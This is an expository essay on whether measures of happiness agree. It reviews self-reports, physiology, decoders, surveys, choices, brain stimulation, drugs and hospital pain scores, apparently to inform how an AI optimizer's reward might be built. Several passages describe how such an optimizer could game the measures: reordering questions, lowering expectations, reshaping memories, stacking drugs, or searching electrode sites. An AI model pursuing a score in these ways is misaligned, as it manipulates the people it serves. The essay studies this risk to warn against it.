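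Contentment is particularly hard to see because it has no obvious facial expression. In the Japanese study, the signed correlation between pleasant feelings and activity in the smiling muscle was 0.10 during an amusing film and about zero during one meant to evoke contentment. Maximizing a score based on faces would therefore favor making people laugh over leaving them contented.

### A bodily reaction that people don't report

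Individual bodily measures may be weak because the useful information is in how they vary together. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, tested this with 51 volunteers, who each looked at 56 photographs for six seconds apiece. After each one, they rated how pleasant they felt and how intense the feeling was. Meanwhile, the researchers measured their pupils, heart rate and skin conductance.

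The individual measures were inconsistent. Pupils widened with more intense feelings, especially pleasant ones, while skin conductance was more strongly linked to intensity for unpleasant feelings. Some volunteers' pupils showed the opposite pattern to the group's. Pupil size and skin conductance each tracked reported intensity, but neither predicted the other from one photograph to the next.

The researchers then analysed the ratings and bodily measures together, looking for a few underlying dimensions. They found two, which explained about 29% and 25% of the variation. Both kinds of measure contributed to the first dimension, but ratings contributed less than 1% to the second. Cuve and colleagues think the second resembles the orienting response, a reflex that prepares a person to take in something new or important.

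If the target is how people feel, the second dimension is an error that the bodily measures share. Several of them move together without a matching change in reported feeling, and this movement was nearly as large as the part that did match reported feeling. Adding another heart or skin sensor would probably record more of the same error. An optimizer rewarded for bodily reactions might also produce it by showing people a stream of surprising things.

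The researchers also trained a program to use the two dimensions to classify each photograph as negative, neutral or positive. It was right 50–60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the second dimension did not improve its accuracy. Even this modest result depended partly on self-report, because the first dimension included the volunteers' own ratings.

### Decoders of pleasantness

A decoder is a program that learns to infer a feeling from recordings of the brain or body. It is not necessarily a more objective measure of happiness than asking people, because someone first has to tell it which recordings are of happy people. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a list of emotions, pick films, music or stories that they expect to evoke each one, and train the program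 to tell the resulting recordings apart. They typically pick material that separates the emotions as clearly as possible, so a decoder's accuracy in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how well it would recognize a mixed or mild feeling at home.

The labels used to train a decoder can come from the material or from the volunteers. A decoder trained on labels from the material learns to tell funny films from sad ones, and may do so partly from features that have nothing to do with feeling. *Toward Objective Assessment of Positive Affect* (Nakagawa, Laohakangvalvit and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. To compare excited pleasure with calm pleasure, the researchers showed 54 adults in Japan eight one-minute videos and analyzed the data from 50 of the adults. Four videos had fast music and dancing, and four had slow music with affectionate dogs or landscapes. The volunteers'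 ratings confirmed that the two sets felt very different.

Three measures of heart-rate variability (how much the time between beats changes) didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of pleasure. Electrical activity at the scalp did, mainly over the back of the head. But the brain does much of its visual processing there, and a dance video looks very different from a landscape. Nakagawa and colleagues warn against treating the pattern as a definite marker of pleasure. They compared group averages and did not train a decoder, but a decoder trained on the same recordings could score well just by detecting dancing.

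Training a decoder on people's own ratings avoids that problem but brings in some of the ratings' errors. Suppose a rating is the sum of happiness and an error. If the error comes from careless turns of the dial, nothing in the brain recording predicts it, so a decoder with enough data averages it out and could become more accurate than the ratings it learned from. But the error may instead come from wanting to please the researcher. The recording may well contain traces of that wish, and if it does, a decoder that predicts ratings as accurately as possible has to learn the error too.

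If happiness has a variance of 1 and politeness a variance of 0.5, a decoder that predicted ratings perfectly would correlate only 0.82 with happiness. Its exact agreement with the ratings could look like confirmation from the brain, but averaging the two would gain nothing. A decoder trained on ratings therefore shouldn't count as an independent measure in a combined score, although it can be useful for someone who can't speak or turn a dial.

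### Three explanations of low coherence

Measurement error is the simplest explanation. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, and most of these studies take only one reading of each measure at a time. Mauss and colleagues therefore think the true figures are higher than 0.49 and 0.28. They also point out that these correlations aren't unusual in psychology. Different methods of measuring the same personality trait correlate at about 0.50, and parents' and teachers' reports of the same child's problems often correlate at 0.30 or less.

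But sensor noise can explain only part of the disagreement between measures. In an experiment by Rattel and colleagues (2020), 44 Austrian students watched 15 film clips. Their skin conductance responses had an average correlation of 0.57 with how aroused they felt, but only 0.22 with how pleasant they felt. Sensor noise lowers both correlations in the same proportion, so it can't explain the gap between them. If both kinds of rating are equally precise, the true correlation between skin conductance and pleasantness is at most 0.22/0.57, or about 0.39, and it is that high only if skin conductance is a perfect measure of arousal. Most of the disagreement between skin conductance and pleasantness must then come from something other than sensor noise.

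A second explanation is that feeling, expression and physiology really are only loosely connected. The heart has to supply the muscles and the skin has to regulate temperature, whatever the person feels. People can also deliberately weaken the connection. When researchers told volunteers to hide their emotions, their reports agreed less with their faces and bodies, and people who habitually hide their feelings tend to show the same pattern.

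The most radical explanation is that emotions have no fixed bodily signature. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* contrasts this view with a "fingerprints hypothesis", according to which each emotion has a characteristic pattern and departures from it come from noise or self-control. Mauss and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a charging bear. On the traditional view, the bear triggers fear, which then produces the racing heart, the flight and the feeling. On the rival view, no single fear state produces these responses. The heart speeds up because the person needs to run, and people call the whole combination fear because it matches their idea of fear. Someone who sees a bear at the zoo may still report some fear but has no reason to run, so their heart doesn't race.

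The evidence doesn't decide between these views. Siegel's result and the people with reversed correlations count against a fixed signature. But *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports that recurring bodily states, identified without using emotion labels, still clustered in some emotional clips more than others. Its volunteers were healthy older adults who all saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. Mauss and colleagues argue that moderate versions of both theories predict some agreement that varies with the person, the measure and the situation, which is what researchers find.

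The dispute matters if an optimizer can act on the brain. If one central mechanism produces the feeling, the facial expression and the pulse, the measures share a source, which is good for averaging, but an optimizer could shift them all by acting on that mechanism. If there is no such mechanism, an optimizer may have to affect each measure separately, which is harder. The measures would then be less likely to fail together, but it would be less clear what their average measures.

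### Why correlations can't settle how to combine

These experiments give the correlation between the measures themselves, but the earlier formulas use the correlation between the measures' errors. Low agreement therefore doesn't establish that the errors are independent, which is when averaging works best. For example, the average correlation of 0.28 between reports and bodily measures could be explained in two ways.

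In the first explanation, a report and a bodily measure measure happiness equally well, with independent errors. Each then has a correlation of 0.53 with happiness, and averaging them raises this to 0.66. In the second, the report measures happiness perfectly, the body measures arousal perfectly, and happiness and arousal have a correlation of 0.28. The report alone then has a correlation of 1 with happiness, and averaging it with the bodily measure lowers this to 0.80. Both explanations predict the same data. The truth is probably between them, but the Austrian results suggest that for skin conductance it is closer to the second.

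High agreement is just as ambiguous. If happiness has a variance of 1, two measures have an error variance of *v*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the measures themselves have a correlation of

(1 + *rv*) / (1 + *v*)

The average correlation of 0.49 between reports and behavior fits an error variance of 1 with practically independent errors as well as it fits an error variance of 3 with an error correlation of 0.32. In the second case, both measures are much less accurate, and they agree partly because their errors are correlated. Someone who laughs and reports amusement out of politeness would contribute to this kind of agreement.

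Adding more measures helps only a little. A single common source with independent errors can usually explain three positive correlations, so three measures rarely show whether there is more than one source. A fourth can show that one source isn't enough. But if one source is enough, the correlations don't show whether it is happiness, excitement or eagerness to please.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Telling people to hide their emotions, for example, identifies a cause of disagreement between measures that people can control. Researchers could also try to change a suspected shared error, such as by making some volunteers keener to please the experimenter while everyone watches the same film. If those volunteers reported more happiness and smiled more, but nothing else suggested that they were enjoying the film more, the two measures would share that error,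 even if they had seemed independent before.

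## Surveys: whether life satisfaction agrees with other evidence about a life

Laboratory experiments compare measures second by second for a few minutes, while surveys cover months or years, usually with a single question, such as how satisfied people are with their life as a whole. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) points out that no gold standard exists for checking the answers. Researchers instead compare these answers with what friends say, where people live, what they leave and what they choose.

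### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two answers may agree because they record the same trait, or only because the same person gave both. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating these explanations by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

Suppose a researcher asks people how happy and how kind they are, and asks a friend of each person the same questions about them. Suppose also that happiness and kindness are unrelated. Each answer is the sum of the trait (variance 1), a "halo" (variance 1), and random noise (variance 0.5). The halo is the rater's tendency to describe this person in flattering terms. It raises both of that rater's answers equally, and the two raters' halos are independent. Each answer then has a variance of 2.5, so two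 answers that share either the trait or the halo correlate at 1/2.5, or 0.40.

| | Happiness, self | Kindness, self | Happiness, friend | Kindness, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, self | 0.80 | | | |
| Kindness, self | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Happiness, friend | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | |
| Kindness, friend | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the diagonal holds each measure's reliability instead of its correlation with itself, which would always be 1. Reliability here means how well a rater's answer would match the same rater's answer on another day.

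The two ratings of happiness correlate at 0.40, and so do people's ratings of their own happiness and their own kindness. These ratings fail Campbell and Fiske's standard that two measures of one trait should agree more than measures of two different traits that share a method. A researcher who had only the self-ratings would conclude that kind people are happier. The reliability of 0.80 would make this finding look solid, even though half of what is stable in each answer is halo.

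According to Replication Index's *Personality and Subjective Well-Being* (2022), halo also affects ratings of personality and life satisfaction in real surveys, which makes the two seem more closely related than they are. Schimmack (2024) therefore used both self-ratings and ratings by other people in five datasets, to control for random and systematic errors.

The example also shows that adding a friend's rating can help more than adding more self-ratings. One self-rating correlates 0.63 with true happiness. Averaging one person's answers to ten happiness questions raises the correlation to only 0.70, because the halo affects all ten answers. Averaging one self-rating with one friend's rating raises it to 0.76.

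The matrix can't detect an error that both methods share. If someone keeps up a cheerful front with everyone, their own rating and their friend's will both be too high, and the researcher will count the front as part of the trait. It also isn't always clear what is a trait and what is a method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists this ambiguity among the problems that have limited the use of modern statistical versions of the matrix.

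### What friends and relatives report

Across 44 samples with 8,897 participants, people's ratings of their own well-being correlated 0.42 on average with ratings by people who knew them. Agreement was higher for happiness and life satisfaction than for positive emotions, and lowest for negative emotions. It was also higher for older people, for questionnaires with several items, and when several informants rated the same person.

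As with the laboratory measures, this correlation doesn't show how accurate either rating is. Friends see only part of someone's life, so a simple average of the two ratings could be less accurate than the self-rating alone.

The two ratings probably also share errors, because friends learn how someone is doing largely from what that person tells them. A friend who only repeats this adds no information. But a friend can also offer an outside view, which measures of the person's own body or brain can't provide.

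### Where people live and what they leave

Economists can infer how pleasant a place is without asking anyone how they feel. If a sunny state had high wages and cheap houses, people would move there until rents rose or wages fell. The higher rents and lower wages that residents accept therefore indicate how much they value living there. Oswald and Wu (2010) compared a ranking of US states based on this reasoning with a ranking by adjusted life satisfaction. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) report in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that the two rankings were correlated.

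Many people don't answer surveys, so the result could have depended on who did. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a later check by Heffetz and Reeves (2019), who used records of the attempts to call each respondent and found no evidence that the details of data collection affected the result. Such details did matter in another US survey, where men and women who were easy to reach were about equally happy, but among people who were hard to reach, men were happier than women.

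An average over a whole state removes most of the independent errors in individual answers, so agreement at the state level is weak evidence of how accurate one person's rating is. Kaiser and Oswald's own research instead uses annual surveys of the same individuals, for up to 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, each with a single whole number. The researchers then checked who moved, separated, changed jobs or went to the hospital in the following year.

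In every country and every domain, people with lower ratings were more likely to leave. For example, Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern remained when Kaiser and Oswald compared people with their own average over the years and allowed for changes in income and family, so it doesn't arise only because some people are both gloomy and restless.

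The single rating also predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital status, in 9 of 12 comparisons. Most of the margins were small. For job changes in the UK, the equation with the rating explained 4.4% of the variation, and the equation with the other variables explained 2.0%. For house moves in Germany, the figures were 9.1% and 8.9%. For house moves in Australia, the other variables predicted better, with 22.0% against 19.5% for the rating. All these equations also included age, the year and each person's general tendency to leave, so the rating accounts for only part of the variation its equation explained.

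This is good evidence that the numbers people give aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about happiness, because each question concerned only one part of life. Someone who has decided to leave a job may also rate it low for that reason, and leaving depends on having somewhere to go. The hospital results are the hardest to interpret, since Kaiser and Oswald concede that a doctor or relative sometimes makes the decision.

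### What people choose

Choices are an attractive addition to ratings because they don't depend on how someone uses a scale. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested how far choices and expected happiness agree. They put hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. One decision was between an $80,000 job that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a $140,000 job that allowed 6. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

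The two answers matched 83% of the time, but the mismatches favored one option more often than the other. The table shows some of these mismatches, with the less favored option listed first. The students' figures exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Decision | Expected the first to be better, chose the second | Expected the second to be better, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
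| Sleep or income, patients | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, students | 23% | 1% |
| Time with friends or income, patients | 14% | 2% |
| Following an interest or a practical career, students | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange, students | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the apple and the orange as a check, because they expected only enjoyment to matter in that choice. Asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the mismatch. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected it to be better fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

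Students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Among students who expected the same happiness from an option, those who expected it to bring more purpose, control over their life, family happiness or social status were more likely to choose it. Even so, expected happiness predicted choices better than all eleven combined.

The same group then studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2014). The participants were 561 US medical students who had just submitted their ranking of residencies, the hospital posts where they would train for three to seven years. For each of their top four choices, they predicted their happiness, their life satisfaction, and their position on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features of each post, such as its prestige and location.

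Prestige affected which post respondents chose but not where they expected to be happier. If two posts differed only by 20 points of prestige on a 100-point scale, respondents had an estimated 62% chance of choosing the more prestigious one and a 50% chance of expecting to be happier there. They also gave more weight to what a partner would want, and less to social life, when choosing a post than when predicting their happiness.

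The researchers also tested whether combining questions would bring the ratings closer to the choices. They used the students' choices to set the weights, which gave the combinations an advantage. For each measure, they calculated how much the importance of each feature differed from its importance in the choices. The ladder question alone had a median error of 63%. Combining it with happiness and life satisfaction reduced this to 58%, but adding predictions of happiness in later periods of life raised it to 69%. The combinations failed to do much better because all the questions gave prestige and the partner's wishes less importance than the choices did.

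People's choices therefore add information that several happiness questions can all miss. But the mismatches between choices and happiness ratings don't show that the ratings were wrong. Respondents gave both answers with the same beliefs about each option, so mistaken predictions can't explain the mismatches. Some people apparently put something else ahead of their own happiness. Anyone who thinks that purpose or family is part of a good life has a reason to include choices in the combination, whereas someone who cares only about how life feels would treat the influence of purpose or family on choices as error.

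People choose before they have the experience, so their choices reflect wanting as well as liking. Choices can also reflect wanting alone, as with the cocaine users who kept pressing a button that gave them no pleasure. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues give smoking as an example of a choice that may reflect people's preferences less accurately than their ratings do.

Ratings given after an experience have a different weakness, which is that they can depend on when people are asked. In an experiment by Falk and Graeber (2020), people randomly assigned to donate money to charity were happier at the end of the session than people who received money, but less happy four weeks later. A system that collected ratings immediately would therefore rank the two experiences in the opposite order from one that waited four weeks.

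### When people use the scale differently

A rating can change even if the feeling doesn't. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes a "reporting function", the rule by which someone turns the intensity of a feeling into a number. Ratings from different people or years are fully comparable only if each one-point step represents the same change in feeling and each score means the same thing across those people or years.

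A classic study found that, a year after winning, lottery winners rated their happiness no higher than other people did. They may have gotten used to being rich, or they may have come to need a better day than before to give the same high rating. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues review several methods that might help.

In one method, survey respondents rate their own lives and the life of a fictional person in a short vignette, which is the same for everyone. Suppose Maria rates her own life 8 and the fictional life 7, while Tom rates his own life 6 and the fictional life 4. Maria rates her own life higher, but Tom places himself further above the fictional person, so he may be better off. Women usually report higher well-being than men, but Montgomery (2022) found that they also rate the people in vignettes higher. After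 correcting for this, she found that women's well-being was lower than men's. The method assumes that everyone imagines the fictional life in the same way and rates it on the same scale as their own. Formal tests have generally rejected these assumptions, although the correction may still improve the estimates.

Another method uses questions that have nothing to do with happiness, such as how dark a circle looks. People's ratings of circles correlate with their ratings of their own well-being. In one dataset, rating habits that carry over from one question to another accounted for roughly two thirds of the differences in how people used the scale. Researchers can use the circle ratings to estimate how far each person's scale is shifted or stretched, then adjust that person's happiness ratings to correct for it. But this method can't detect a change that affects only how someone rates happiness.

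Remembered ratings address that kind of change more directly. Suppose someone rated their life 5 last year and rates it 8 now. If they now also give last year an 8, their standards have probably fallen and their life has not improved. If they still give it a 5, the improvement is more likely to be real. Studies using this approach have found mixed evidence on whether people's scales shift. The approach usually assumes that people remember the past accurately, so Fabian (2022) also asked participants what rating they thought they had given at the time.

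This is one of the few available checks on a system that raises ratings by lowering people's expectations. The system could defeat the check by changing how people remember the past, for example by often reminding them how miserable they were before they started using it.

### When someone benefits from a high rating

Nobody was trying to raise the ratings in these surveys, and ratings can be easy to change. The economist Angus Deaton reports that people rated their own lives much lower when a question about the state of the country came just before the ladder question. The psychologist William Pavot considers such effects generally minimal and recommends putting questions in random order. Random order counters accidental effects, but an optimizer that controlled the questionnaire could choose whichever order produced the highest ratings.

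Correlations might not reveal the problem. Suppose an optimizer persuades everyone in the happiness and kindness example to rate their happiness two points higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any correlation in the matrix. Similarly, if a company coached all its employees to rate their jobs one point higher, those with the lowest ratings would still be the most likely to quit.

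Comparing averages over time would be more informative. If job ratings rose by a point but as many people quit as before, the ratings would look suspicious. But a company could offer a large bonus for staying another year, and then ratings would rise and fewer people would quit, just as if the job had become better.

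## Clinical cases and drug trials: one brain behind every measure

The company in the last example needed two tricks, coaching to raise the ratings and a bonus to stop people quitting. A single drug or electrode that acts directly on the brain might raise every measure, because a spoken rating, a smile, a pulse and a brain scan all depend on the same nervous system. Doctors and psychologists have tried enough drugs and electrodes on people to test this idea, often while treating something else.

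### Electrodes that lift several measures

Before epilepsy surgery, surgeons often place electrodes in a patient's brain and pass small currents through them to find out what each area does. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes the best-known case, a 16-year-old girl called A.K. The team tested 85 sites, according to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, and A.K. began to laugh when they stimulated one group of sites in an area the size of a postage stamp. She felt amused and always attributed it to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the doctors standing around. Her explanations were wrong, but her amusement may well have been real. Asking people why they are happy is therefore a poor way to find out whether electrical stimulation is causing their happiness.

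Stimulation deeper in the brain can also produce a smile and a good mood together. Okun and colleagues (2004), in *What's in a "smile?"*, stimulated the region of the nucleus accumbens in one patient with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Stimulating either side of the brain produced euphoria and a half smile on the opposite side of the face, and both effects stopped when the current stopped.

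In *Smile and laughter induction and intraoperative predictors of response*, Haq and colleagues (2010) followed six OCD patients with electrodes in the same region. Five smiled at least once during the operation, and at higher voltages some of the smiles turned into natural laughter. As the voltage rose, mood improved at sites where the current produced smiles and tended to get worse at the others. An optimizer looking only for smiles would therefore have found better moods too. But smiles and laughter were less common when the team repeated the test one and two months later, and after that they stopped.

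Bijanki, Manns, Inman and colleagues (2019) recorded more measures at once in *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy*. They stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibers linking regions involved in emotion and memory, in three epilepsy patients. The first was a 23-year-old woman who did not know which trials were shams with no current. The table shows seven of her 30-second trials, in the order they took place.

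| Current (milliamps) | What she reported | Face | Rise in skin conductance (microsiemens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sham) | Nothing | No smile noted | 1–3 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | No smile noted | 1–3 |
| 1.0 | Happy | Smiled and laughed | Over 10 |
| 0 (sham) | Still relaxed and happy | No smile | Under 1 |
| 0 (sham) | Anxious about her surgery | No smile noted | 1–3 |
| 2.5 | Happy, even after the current stopped | No smile noted | Over 10 |
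| 3.5 | Relaxed, as on the trial before | Smiled on the right side | 6–10 |

At 1 milliamp, her report, her face and her sweating all changed together. On the next sham stimulation she still felt happy, but the smile and the skin response had gone. The researchers report that skin conductance and heart rate rose with the current, yet her largest skin responses came at 1 and 2.5 milliamps, not at the highest setting.

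Her heart rate also shows that a score depends heavily on what it counts as a good sign. It averaged about 102 beats per minute in the half hour before a long period of stimulation and 113 during it, although laughter and movement disturbed the recording. A score that counted a calm pulse as a sign of happiness would have fallen while she was smiling and joking.

Less direct measures changed too. During stimulation, she rated photographs of faces as happier than she did under sham stimulation. When the researchers asked her to think of something sad, she remembered her dog dying but added, "I don't feel sad about it right now." Later she had to be awake for part of her brain surgery, and she woke up crying with fear. The current relaxed her enough for the team to stop her sedative. Her anxiety returned when they switched the current off and went away when they switched it back on.

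The other two patients also smiled, laughed and felt better. One of them started with a happiness rating of 8 out of 10. At the strongest setting her happiness rose by 20% and her relaxation by 60%, and her pain fell by 40%.

One measure did distinguish the first patient's artificial smiles from natural ones. After stimulation, a slow brain rhythm changed significantly at 43 of 127 recording sites, compared with 7 after sham stimulation. Ten ordinary social smiles from earlier days showed no such pattern. Someone who knew which rhythm to check could therefore have detected the stimulation from a brain recording. She may still have been happy, because the rhythm may only show that a current had just passed through the area. The ten social smiles are also an imperfect comparison, because people often smile socially without being especially happy.

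Such sites are hard to find by accident. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 500 epilepsy patients with about 10,000 electrode contacts in total. After excluding responses that might have come from the epilepsy itself, it found that stimulation produced happiness at 37 contacts in nine patients and fear at 35 contacts in 16 patients. About one contact in 270 produced happiness, but surgeons put electrodes where they suspect epilepsy, so the proportion could be different elsewhere in the brain.

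The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, has a reputation for producing ecstasy because a few patients have described intense serenity, or oneness with the universe, during stimulation there. But in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, a study of 50 people, only 11 of 342 pairs of electrodes produced any emotion, mostly anxiety. Stimulating a random site there is more likely to do nothing, or to frighten someone, than to please them. An optimizer that could test thousands of sites and keep the best could search for the rare pleasant ones instead of relying on chance.

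### Laughter without mirth

Other interventions make people laugh without making them happy. Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Ictal laughter induced by repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in stroke patients*, describe two men, aged 48 and 42, who were receiving magnetic pulses over the left motor cortex to help them recover the use of an arm. Both began to laugh uncontrollably, for up to 40 seconds at a time. One called it "not funny at all" and felt embarrassed and confused. The other felt restless and uneasy afterwards. The laughter stopped when the doctors moved the coil to the front of the head and started again when they moved it back. Jiao and Xu suspect the laughter was a kind of seizure, but the first patient's brain recording didn't confirm it, and the second patient declined to have a recording.

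Something similar happens without stimulation in pseudobulbar affect. Brain damage or disease causes fits of laughing or crying that don't match what the person feels. When doctors treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, some patients laugh or cry. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a review of emotion research for psychiatrists, those who laugh report real mirth, but those who cry report no sadness.

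Stimulation can have different effects even at neighboring sites. In *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth*, Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006) stimulated the right cingulate gyrus, close to the bundle in Bijanki's study, and their patient smiled and laughed without feeling amused. *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* contrasts this with the happiness of Bijanki's first patient, whose electrode was on the left. The side of the brain can't be the whole explanation, because Bijanki's other two patients had electrodes on the right and their moods improved too.

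Combining measures works well against this kind of failure. A score based on faces would rate the two stroke patients as delighted, while the minimum rule would give them a low score because their own reports didn't improve. But the same rule would give a high score to stimulation of the cingulum bundle, unless it penalized a fast pulse. An optimizer that could choose the stimulation site would move the electrode from the motor cortex to a site where the measures agree.

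That might be a success, because all the evidence suggests that Bijanki's patients really did feel happier, so the combination would have favored real happiness over fake happiness. None of these cases shows the worst possibility from the theory, an intervention that raises every measure without any accompanying feeling. A case report may not be able to show it, since a patient in that state would smile and say that they felt wonderful.

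### Drugs compared with placebo

Drugs reach far more people than electrodes do, and researchers can give the same volunteers a placebo on another day. In such trials, amphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy) typically raise ratings of euphoria along with heart rate and blood pressure.

One pill can therefore raise both someone's ratings and their pulse. Because a racing heart is an unlikely sign of contentment, a designer might add a calm pulse to a happiness score to exclude stimulants. But if a beta blocker, an ordinary heart medicine, kept the pulse down without reducing the euphoria, an optimizer could get around this by combining the two drugs.

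Drugs can also change one measure without changing another. In Fischman's experiment, the low dose of cocaine increased button presses but not ratings. Similarly, suppose volunteers on some drug smiled less than usual at a favorite food but said they liked it as much as ever. A researcher with only the ratings would conclude that the drug had no effect. A researcher who also recorded their faces would see the disagreement but couldn't tell what caused it. The drug might have reduced pleasure too slightly for the volunteers to notice, or it might have affected expression without affecting pleasure.

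The drug evidence supports a weaker claim than the argument about a single nervous system suggests. Measures that depend on the same brain don't have to move together. But an optimizer needs only one drug, or one combination of drugs, that raises them all.

### The patient who asked for more

In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published an article about a patient whose happiness depended on the setting of a stimulator. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes him as a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety who already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

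At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished and he had a huge smile. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much," and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men settled on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both ratings. The next day he asked for a higher setting, to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The patient went home, and after a while he stopped coming to his checkups.

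More measures would not have settled this disagreement. An optimizer using only happiness ratings might have chosen 4 or 5 volts. Adding a measure of anxiety would have ruled out 5 and left 4, the kind of setting the patient wanted and the doctor refused.

People who object to the 4-volt setting may be making any of three complaints. The first is that the measures are false and the man only seemed happy. There is little evidence for this, since his ratings and his smile agreed, and he asked for more a day later, when the stimulator was back at 3 volts and he was no longer euphoric. However, he may have asked more because he wanted the stimulation than because he liked it. Nautilus describes an American woman, first reported in 1986, who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found it erotic and spent whole days stimulating herself, until she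 had an open sore on the finger she used. She clearly wanted the current, but she may no longer have been enjoying it.

Others may accept that the happiness is real but object to how it came about. Synofzik told his patient that people should leave room for natural mood swings so that they can experience good events as good. The memory of the dead dog raises a similar worry, because someone who can't feel sad may not respond properly to a loss. Yet few people would object to using the same current to help the same woman through brain surgery. The objection is more convincing when the setting is permanent than when it provides an hour of relief.

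The remaining objection is that happiness is not all that matters. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing considers a machine that maximizes happiness by putting electrodes in everyone's brain and keeping them in "vacuous, drooling euphoria." He accepts that people would feel happy but doesn't think they would be living well. The woman with the button had lost interest in her husband and children, which on this view was a loss even if she enjoyed every minute.

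A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of people's feelings matters, cares as much as anyone about false measures, because to a hedonist a smile without pleasure is worthless. But a hedonist sees nothing wrong with using an electrode in itself. In the woman's case, the hedonist would object only to the irregular heartbeat she developed, her family's unhappiness and any pleasure she missed later. If 4 volts had been safe, the effect had lasted and nobody else had suffered, the hedonist would say that Synofzik should have turned up the voltage. Synofzik and his colleagues partly agreed. They saw nothing necessarily unethical about raising happiness in this way, and objected mainly to the cost, the risks and the lack of evidence that it would help.

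Adding more measures of how someone feels addresses only the objection that the measures are false. Designers who object to how a system raises happiness have to restrict its methods, for example by forbidding it to use implants or drugs without a doctor's approval. Designers who value friendship or family for its own sake have to include it in the score separately.

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression and worked on Bijanki's study, sets a different limit. She told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. A score that stopped rising at zero would remove the incentive to raise the stimulation to 4 volts, and also the incentive to make a contented person happier.

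### Hospitals paid partly on pain scores

Opioid painkillers gave US hospitals a possible way to raise their patient survey scores. From October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, held back a small part of its payments to hospitals and redistributed the money according to performance. Part of the performance score came from a survey that asked patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Hospitals could improve the answers through better care, but many doctors feared that hospitals would press them to prescribe more opioids.

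Prescribing more opioids may not have improved the answers. Patients may be grateful to a doctor who prescribes what they ask for, but a hospital's average could depend more on its nurses and on how well it manages pain before people go home.

The incentive was also small. By 2017 Medicare was holding back 2% of its basic payments, the survey counted for a quarter of the score, and pain was one of eight topics in the survey. Pain therefore accounted for about 0.06% of basic payments, or roughly $60,000 for a hospital that received $100 million. National opioid prescribing peaked in 2012 and then fell while the payments were in force. A large effect therefore seems unlikely, although prescribing might have fallen faster without the pain questions. Managers may also have pushed for higher scores for reasons other than this payment.

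Medicare's administrators decided in 2016 to drop the pain questions from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 fiscal year. They knew of no good evidence that the questions had increased prescribing, but they wanted to remove any pressure doctors might feel. In 2018 the survey began asking whether staff had talked to patients about their pain, and in 2019 the administrators removed those questions too.

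The formula already combined pain ratings with deaths, infections and spending, but it didn't measure whether patients were still taking opioids months after leaving the hospital. A hospital that overprescribed opioids could therefore have done well on every part of the score. Dropping the pain ratings removed one reason to overprescribe, but it also removed a reward for treating pain well.

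## Machine-learning experiments: training against several imperfect scores at once

Nobody could check whether the hospital payments left patients better off overall, because Medicare had no correct measure to compare with its formula. Machine-learning researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a much better score as the target. They optimize a language model against weak scores, then measure the result with the better score, which they kept out of the optimization.

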